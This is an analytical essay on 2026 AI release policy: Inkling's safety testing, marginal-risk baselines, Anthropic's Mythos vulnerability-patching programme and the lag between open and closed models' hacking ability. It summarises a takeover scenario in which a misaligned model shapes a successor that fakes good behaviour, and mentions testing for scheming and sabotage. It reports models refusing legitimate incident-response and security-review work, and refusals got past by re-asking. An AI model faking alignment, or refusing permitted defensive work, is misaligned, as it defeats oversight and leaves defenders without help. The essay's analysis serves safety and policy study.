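Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted that the company's founder, Mira Murati, had been at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and promoted it as one that businesses could adapt to their own needs.

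Thinking Machines' own staff measured what Inkling knew about hacking and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge. They also tried a broad range of harmful requests in 17 languages, including some that used images or sound. They paired these with harmless requests that looked similar, which shows whether a model refuses too much as well as too little.

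Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, for instance in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Thinking Machines says that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models, and that those assessing safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than the safeguards of those models.

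Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions still performed comparably to other open models. As described, this study was narrower than OpenAI's, because OpenAI also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking. The difference may not matter much, because Wallace and colleagues traced most of their gains in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser, and their hacking training achieved little. But a stronger model might benefit more from such training.

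Thinking Machines would release Inkling only if it added no material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. The company assessed both whether Inkling was more capable than those models and whether its handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make a harmful ability easier to use.

Inkling's ordinary test scores make the conclusion plausible. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model solved 64% of the tasks in a test of command-line work, compared with 83% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. For weapons and hacking, however, the card gives only conclusions. Its safety scores mostly measure how the model responds to harmful requests, which a user can change by fine-tuning. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. Outsiders can therefore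 check OpenAI's reasoning in some detail but have to trust Thinking Machines for much of its own.

The company showed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on the same day but held back its weights until testing was complete. It released them on July 30, with the same conclusion about risk. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), this version needs less than a third of the memory of the larger one and beats it on several coding tests. This shows why a company should consider how easy a model is to run as well as how capable it is.

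### A plan for stronger models

Thinking Machines expects that its later models will need more than testing. It proposes asking, before each release, whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. Testing addresses the first question. The ecosystem is ready when organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers have developed defensive tools that work on a large scale. A model too dangerous to release today may therefore become safe enough to release later without being changed.

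To help build these defences, the company would widen access in steps:

1. Selected defenders use the model through a monitored API to find weaknesses and patch their systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools. The winners of a US military competition in automated security had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals under controlled conditions.
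4. The public gets monitored access.
5. The company publishes the weights.

The steps have no fixed order and need not end in publication. At each point the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It already sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it would earn money from some of the steps before publication. That gives it a reason both to carry out those steps properly and to prolong them.

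Thinking Machines warns that the steps must follow one another quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. If a team spends six months learning to stop attacks by one model, attackers may have a better one by then. But evidence of readiness is slow to gather because patching is slow. The company does not explain whether to take the next step or keep waiting if the evidence is still missing when time runs out. It admits that it has not yet decided what evidence would justify each step, what would halt the process, or how to measure readiness, and it promises a more detailed framework.

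Thinking Machines also hopes to make its models less dangerous by leaving certain documents out of the training data. Much of biology depends on specific experimental findings that a model may be unable to deduce. The company cites early studies in which such filtering lowered scores on harmful tasks and left other abilities intact. But OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, and the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous documents, though, so this result doesn't settle whether filtering works.

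### What tests miss and what users miss

Months of logs from a hosted gpt-oss would have shown very little about what the model could do after an attacker spent a million dollars training it for harmful uses. Laboratory testers could find that out directly, and they could study the risk of a biological attack without waiting for someone to attempt one.

But most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon, and its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple supporting software and expected that better tools might improve the model's results. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison at the time of release can't establish how much harm may follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further. Public use shows how ordinary people combine a model with other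 tools, which requests they repeat thousands of times, and which safeguards fail in long conversations.

Neither good test results nor logs showing little misuse prove that a model is safe, though for different reasons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A model that fails a task in testing may succeed for someone with a better method. Logs may show little misuse because attackers are waiting for the weights.

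The tests were good enough for gpt-oss because its weak hacking result fitted everything else known about the model, and its biology results were close to those of models already available. A stronger model leaves less room for error. Zhang notes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Thinking Machines' hosted fine-tuning could supply some of the missing evidence, since outsiders may modify the model in ways its maker didn't think of.

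### Does the accepted risk creep upward?

Marginal risk is the extra risk a model creates compared with a baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If the baseline includes those models, each new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

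Suppose developers accept any open model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, and each release uses the full allowance. (The figure is invented, and nobody can measure danger so exactly.) The level of danger after n releases, relative to the start, is then 1.05 multiplied by itself n times:

- after 10 releases: 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6
- after 20 releases: 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7

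No single developer has done anything that looks reckless. Better testing might not catch the increase, because some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several percentage points wide, enough to hide a small change. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger without any one of them being a clear jump, and they urged developers to consider absolute risk too.

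The baseline rose between the two releases. In August 2025, OpenAI found that neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack without hints. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could both get far into the attack simulation that British and American government testers used. The simulations differed, so the results can't be compared directly, but the standard "no worse than existing open models" clearly permitted more in 2026 than a year earlier. It also permitted more on July 30, when Inkling-Small came out, than on July 15, because Moonshot had published K3's weights in between.

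Developers can reasonably reply that if an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one prevents little and deprives everyone else of its benefits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six large AI companies refer to this kind of comparison in their safety policies, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic's policy at the time described the added risk of relaxing its safeguards in such a case as small. The same reasoning counts against a closed period for such a model. If OpenAI had hosted gpt-oss for six months before releasing its weights, an attacker could have used Kimi K2 in the meantime.

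The strength of this reply depends on the kind of harm. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* describes a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other such laboratories is a poor excuse. This is right for accidents, since a second careless laboratory adds its own chance of a leak. Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker who already has one adequate model gains little from another with the same abilities. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect harms such as bad health advice to grow with the number of users, however many similar models exist. They also warn that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone.

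They also doubt that a company can accurately judge a competitor's model and safeguards. This objection is strong when the competitor's model is closed, but weaker when the weights are public, since anyone can then test the model, as OpenAI did with three rivals. But a developer has to test competitors' models as hard as its own. OpenAI did not, though the error probably made gpt-oss look worse rather than better.

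The reply therefore holds for many single decisions about misuse, but it doesn't answer the complaint about those decisions taken together. Each company takes its rivals' conduct as given, and its own release becomes part of the baseline for the next company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) foresaw a worse version, in which companies also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release, so each would behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

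A fixed ceiling, such as OpenAI's High threshold, would stop the creep as long as every developer observed it. But once one developer publishes a model above it, the others can again argue that their restraint achieves little. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's own policy lets it relax its safeguards if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.

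Better defences would also help, because they reduce the harm that every model can do, including those already published. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that they could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. This is the strongest reason for Thinking Machines to ask about the ecosystem as well as the model. Asking about the ecosystem matters most when a developer's model is well ahead of every open one, because its release would set a new baseline and the developer could not justify it by pointing to a rival's model.

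## Claude Mythos Preview: what defenders did with a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave months of access to partners who could fix their own software, and published figures on the results. Anthropic never released the model's weights or planned to, so the case can't show what happens when a closed period ends in an open release. But it is the best available evidence on whether defenders who get a model first repair their systems, because OpenAI's partners in 2019 only studied the threat and Moonshot's customers had only eleven days.

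### Nine weeks, then a partial release

Anthropic employees started using an early version of the model on February 24, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). On April 7, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced a programme of the same name that gave hosted access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

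Anthropic justified the restriction by pointing to software flaws the model had already found. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were in sectors mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. Glasswing partners could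 use Mythos 5, which answers such requests itself.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both versions on the orders of the US government, which feared their hacking abilities. The government lifted its restrictions at the end of June, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

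The public waited nine weeks after the April announcement for a model of this class, and even then did not get its full hacking ability. Anthropic ended the wait when it judged its classifiers strong enough, without requiring a particular number of repairs first. A developer that publishes weights can't end a closed period this way, because anyone could run the model without the classifiers.

### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws

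Mozilla has documented its repairs in the most detail. In April, it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Mythos Preview, and concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, which was generally available, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

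Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains the method. Engineers built a harness, a program that gives a model instructions and tools, on top of Mozilla's existing testing system. The model looks for a flaw in a particular file, writes a test case that should trigger it, and runs the test. It can then discard any suspected flaw it can't reproduce, which eliminates many of the false alarms that had made earlier AI bug reports a nuisance. Many copies of the model work on different files at once. Mozilla's staff then remove duplicates, rank the flaws, and write, test and ship the fixes.

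Mozilla developed this system with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. The rise from 22 fixes to 271 therefore reflects a better method as well as a better model, and Mozilla credits both. A team without such a system would have spent part of its head start building one.

More than 100 people also contributed code to the repairs. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The April total includes fixes for flaws found in other ways.

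Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger a high-severity flaw. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla generally doesn't build attacks to test whether this is possible, so a high rating doesn't establish that it is. The fixes made Firefox safer, but nobody knows how many attacks they prevented.

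The models' failures also showed that a single design change had blocked a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody had yet found. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code, by tampering with certain basic objects in a more privileged part of the program. Mozilla responded by making those objects unchangeable by default. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times and failed every time.

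Mozilla could move quickly because it owns the code, employs the engineers and sends updates directly to users. Even so, it normally keeps bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some people are slow to update. It hasn't published how many users installed Firefox 150 or how soon.

### Results from the other partners

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. The model also helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

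The report mentions that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This is decent evidence that large software companies used the time to fix flaws, but the report doesn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Some of the secrecy was justified because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The software industry's custom is to wait 90 days after discovery before publishing details, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. But companies can still publish totals under this custom, and Anthropic could have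 answered much of Schneier's complaint by reporting how many flaws its partners had patched.

### Where open-source repairs slow down

Anthropic has published much better figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and which companies everywhere build into their products. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found there:

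| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patches installed by users | No figure |

The first delay comes at review, because people have to reproduce each possible flaw and judge how serious it is. Security firms had checked only about one in six. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports out without this review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to sort out the false alarms themselves. Anthropic also lacked the capacity to report many of the flaws that reviewers had already confirmed.

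The longer delay comes after the report. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12%. In May the share was even lower. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May 22 as 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or 6%. Over the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3:

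- reported: (5,087 − 1,596) ÷ 164 ≈ 21.3
- patched: (629 − 97) ÷ 164 ≈ 3.2

The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that rate of patching, clearing it would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

In its May report, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90-day window, which had only just begun, and predicted that many more would follow soon. More followed, but fewer than that explanation suggests. Even if every patch counted by November was for one of the 1,596 flaws reported before May 22, 967 of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later. Some will never need one, because the bug report was mistaken or the maintainer decided that the flaw didn't matter. Anthropic also misses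 some patches that maintainers release unannounced.

Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, so it is of little use for estimating how long the rest will take. Several maintainers told the company that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code did much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for scanning and fixing code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos Preview and already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. A shortage of people to make repairs seems to have held defenders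 back more than a shortage of powerful models. Anthropic still initially offered 25 times as much in model credits as it donated to open-source security, although partners can also use the model to write patches.

### An outside check of the figures

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard in September with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, which may explain part of the gap. Outsiders could not confirm the higher number.

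Garrity also found that Claude overrates the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's own May figures, reviewers also agreed with Claude's high or critical rating for only 62% of the flaws they checked. If the partners relied on similar ratings, their total of 10,000 serious flaws is probably too high, though the true number would still be in the thousands.

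False alarms and duplicate reports take time from the people who write patches. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl. Of the five vulnerabilities Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was real. Maintainers of other projects had already patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Waiting for a review reduces false alarms but makes duplicates more likely.

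### From patch to installation

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer has released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it widely. The fix protects users only once they install it, but Anthropic publishes no installation figures for open-source software or for its partners' products, so there is less evidence about this step than about the earlier ones.

A published patch can increase the risk to people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that the patch repairs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which models the release of an AI system as a game, cites evidence that turning a patch into a working attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks. Anthropic therefore urged organisations to install patches faster and to adopt protections that don't depend on any single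 patch arriving in time, such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logs.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks with Mythos may have been enough for defenders. They have in mind companies that control important software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. It is plausible that such companies could find and fix flaws in their own products in that time, but open-source projects needed longer. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, when it launched Fable 5, attackers could have searched for the same flaws when maintainers had patched only around one in sixteen of those reported to them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves expect biological defences, such as vaccines and equipment stockpiles, to take far longer than software repairs.

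### Who was left out

By June, Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At most, about one in a thousand of them had access. The programme's reach extended beyond its members, because fixing widely used software can protect everyone who uses it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But such fixes do little for an organisation whose weakness is in its own code or settings, or one that has already been attacked.

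Hugging Face was in that last situation in July 2026, when its security team tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards could not distinguish a team investigating an attack from someone planning one.

Hugging Face said that after the team switched to GLM-5.2, AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Running this open-weight model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. The company advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

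The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a similar problem outside an emergency. A team set out to review the security of its own open-source project with Fable 5 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but one stopped early and the other tried to hand the review over to a less capable model.

To release Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic had accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. It reported that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about hacking. The share must be far higher for security teams, so the classifiers that made a public release possible put much of the inconvenience on defenders outside the programme.

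Exemptions for verified defenders could ease this problem. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, argued that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards. That may be too strong, because Anthropic was already running a Cyber Verification Program by late May for work such as security testing and research, and expanded it in October. But a team under attack may not have time to apply, and even with an exemption, using a hosted service would mean sending sensitive records to another company. A team can run an open-weight model on its own machines without applying for an exemption or sharing those records.

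### The argument against holding models back

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes restrictions like the one on Mythos for a different reason. The blog belongs to the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The post tentatively argues that a company shouldn't delay public access to a model unless it also slows down its development and internal use.

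The author worries mainly that an AI system, or a few people controlling one, could take over. In this account, a company first uses a new model internally to help build a more capable successor. The internal model's goals shape its successor's, so a misaligned model that does most of the research can produce a misaligned successor. Safety tests before the successor's public release come too late, because the successor may already be able to fake good behaviour, and competition will push the company to release it.

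Holding models back from the public does not stop this process and makes it harder for outsiders to see. The company's employees work with systems that the rest of society has never used, so officials and the public learn too late what AI can do. As this gap widens, more power concentrates in the company. Society also loses useful applications in the meantime, such as help with safety research and coordination between groups.

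The author guesses that giving access only to selected partners loses most of these benefits. A few dozen companies can test a model on their own problems, but they can't replace a large public discovering what the model can do and learning how far AI has advanced.

The author concedes that delay helps limit near-term misuse, but finds its medium-term effect unclear and its long-run effect probably bad. The author says the biggest drawback of public access is plausibly that it helps rival companies speed up their own AI research. But the author considers the risk of a catastrophe from models at Mythos' level quite low, and would have released Mythos soon after training.

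Glasswing's results count against part of this argument. Mozilla got most of what it needed from selected access, and a public release would have given attackers the same tool before Firefox 150 was ready. For repairing software, a few well-chosen partners can provide much of the benefit. But counting patches can't show whether society understands AI well enough, which is the author's larger concern. The restriction also attracted attention, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that warnings from companies with early access made US officials more interested in controlling AI risks. Some public awareness therefore developed without a public release, although it led to a hurried ban.

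The objection is much weaker when a developer sells hosted access to everyone from the start and delays only the weights. The public can use the model and see what it can do, so the gap that worries the author stays small. The gap grows when the developer first limits access to selected defenders, but that stage also gives them a head start over attackers.

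## How soon rivals publish an equivalent model

Anthropic's partners had a head start only while nobody could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Critics of delayed release argue that such head starts never last, because another developer soon publishes an equivalent. In 2019, for example, two students published their copy of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced the model. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026, the Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (2026) judged that such precautions barely matter: "If not GLM-5.3, then another model."

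Whether this is right depends mainly on the open-closed lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it on given tests.

### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

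When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, however, the lag was only 64 days. The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The 64-day figure is more useful for planning a delay, because it measures the time between the closed model and its open equivalent. Moonshot's own closed period accounts for 12 of those days. Raschka's figures for other well-known open models range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

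Using an index of general ability that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at about 4.4 months by a different route. It uses METR's data on the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can:

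2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla found a doubling time of only 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but small errors in either rate would change that estimate a lot.

These figures all describe general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag in hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some solvable by a technically minded beginner and others meant for experts. It also ran them on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own hacking index.

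### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, had several different lags on the same day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the shortest, based on another Artificial Analysis index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
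| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks. It has fewer networks than short tasks, and when a model stalls on a network, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan far ahead.

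Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai's share price reacts to its place in the well-known rankings, which gives the company a reason to concentrate on the abilities those rankings measure. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't train for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate the gap, since people often run them through outside hosting companies whose copies of the open models can perform worse than the originals.

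All these measurements start when a closed model reaches the public. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic tend to test a model for months before release, while Z.ai probably needs only days and can keep improving its own model in the meantime. If a closed developer tests for longer, the measured lag therefore gets shorter, even if its rivals learn nothing new.

The lag also doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach today's frontier. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on yaroslavvb's count because it equalled GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 already scored nine points higher on the same index. If closed models improve suddenly, open models could take longer to match them than they did last time. AISI warned of this in July when discussing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities had improved more sharply than almost any it had tested.

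### When open models reached the level of Mythos

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. Less than four months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had completed the same attack once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was not yet equal to the two best closed models, which had succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

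Its successor, K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on June 9, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights just under five months later. If Mythos 5 hacks at least as well as Mythos Preview, K3.1 Pro also reached Mythos Preview's level, within seven months of Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing.

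That was slightly faster than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had predicted in June. It was also much too soon for open-source maintainers, who by then had patched only a small share of the flaws reported to them.

AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July, which counts against Mozilla's faster trend for open models, at least in hacking. The best closed models had improved in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although its builders had not planted a route for them to find. A constant lag is therefore only mildly reassuring. Open models are not catching up with the frontier, but they keep improving, and hospitals and water utilities have to withstand attackers who can download them.

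### A limit on what a delay can achieve

The lag sets a simple upper limit on the value of a closed period. Counting from the day outsiders first use the model, a delay can keep a capability from people who rely on open models for at most

min(length of the closed period, time until an equivalent open model appears)

Suppose Anthropic had planned to publish the weights of Mythos 5 a year after its launch. K3.1 Pro matched it on AISI's tests after about five months, so the delay would have given useful protection for at most about five months, the shorter of the two periods. For the other seven months, it would have withheld the benefits of the weights while protecting few people. A three-month delay would have given up to three months of useful protection.

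If a developer trails existing open models, rivals have already published an equivalent, so the useful delay is zero. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, 2026, K3.1 Pro, which had a higher score on Raschka's index, had been available for almost a month. Waiting longer would have achieved nothing unless Ergo had some dangerous ability that K3.1 Pro lacked.

When Moonshot launched K3 in July, the model trailed the best closed models but led the open ones. Moonshot kept the weights closed for 11 days. The next strong rival was GLM-5.3, which beat K3 on many tests. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights around August 28, 43 days after K3's launch. If Moonshot had waited 90 days, the limit would have been min(90, 43) = 43 days, about a month more than its actual delay allowed.

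A developer can't know in advance when a rival will publish an equivalent model. The measurements suggest two to seven months for a model at the frontier, so a year-long delay would probably lose most of its usefulness before it ended. That could happen even sooner if attackers can use something other than an equivalent model. In Commey's model, the delay ends for each attacker when the first substitute that works for them becomes available.

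### Where a matching score overstates the danger

Two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in a particular ability, so Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the lag as a single distance. K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but in the British and American tests it was far behind at turning a known flaw into a working attack. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. Axios reported a similar split for GLM-5.3, which in Z.ai's own tests beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws but trailed it at exploiting them.

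Even a truly equivalent model is useful only to people who can run it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year, so an amateur limited to one may have to wait several months longer than the headline lag suggests. This extra wait gives little protection against organisations. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that Alibaba's cloud division and a platform using Huawei chips could run K3 by the day after its release.

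Real attackers also need some skill, because they have to find a way into the network and avoid detection. In AISI's simulated attacks, the model starts inside a network with nobody defending it or watching for alarms.

### Where it understates the danger

An open model can also be more useful to an attacker than a closed model with the same score. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for their joint tests, but those safeguards are on for ordinary customers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

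The open model is also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 45 tries with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. AISI's scores don't reflect this advantage because it gave the models equal amounts of text to work with, not equal budgets.

Many attacks don't need the best model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. The method worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An open model six to seven months behind the frontier could thus threaten users of a browser whose developers had been among the quickest to fix flaws.

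### Distillation

Rivals can use a hosted model to catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They don't get the weights, but they can copy some of the model's abilities for much less than those abilities cost to develop.

Sources disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main explanation for Z.ai's progress. The company built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits the improvement to much more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. A rival can't copy those tasks, or the systems for running them, from another model's answers.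 Interconnects grants that Chinese labs could use recently published methods for extracting a closed model's hidden reasoning on a large scale.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so badly at exploiting flaws. This is plausible because a hosted model that refuses to write attacks gives a model trained on its outputs few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on the hosted model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities.

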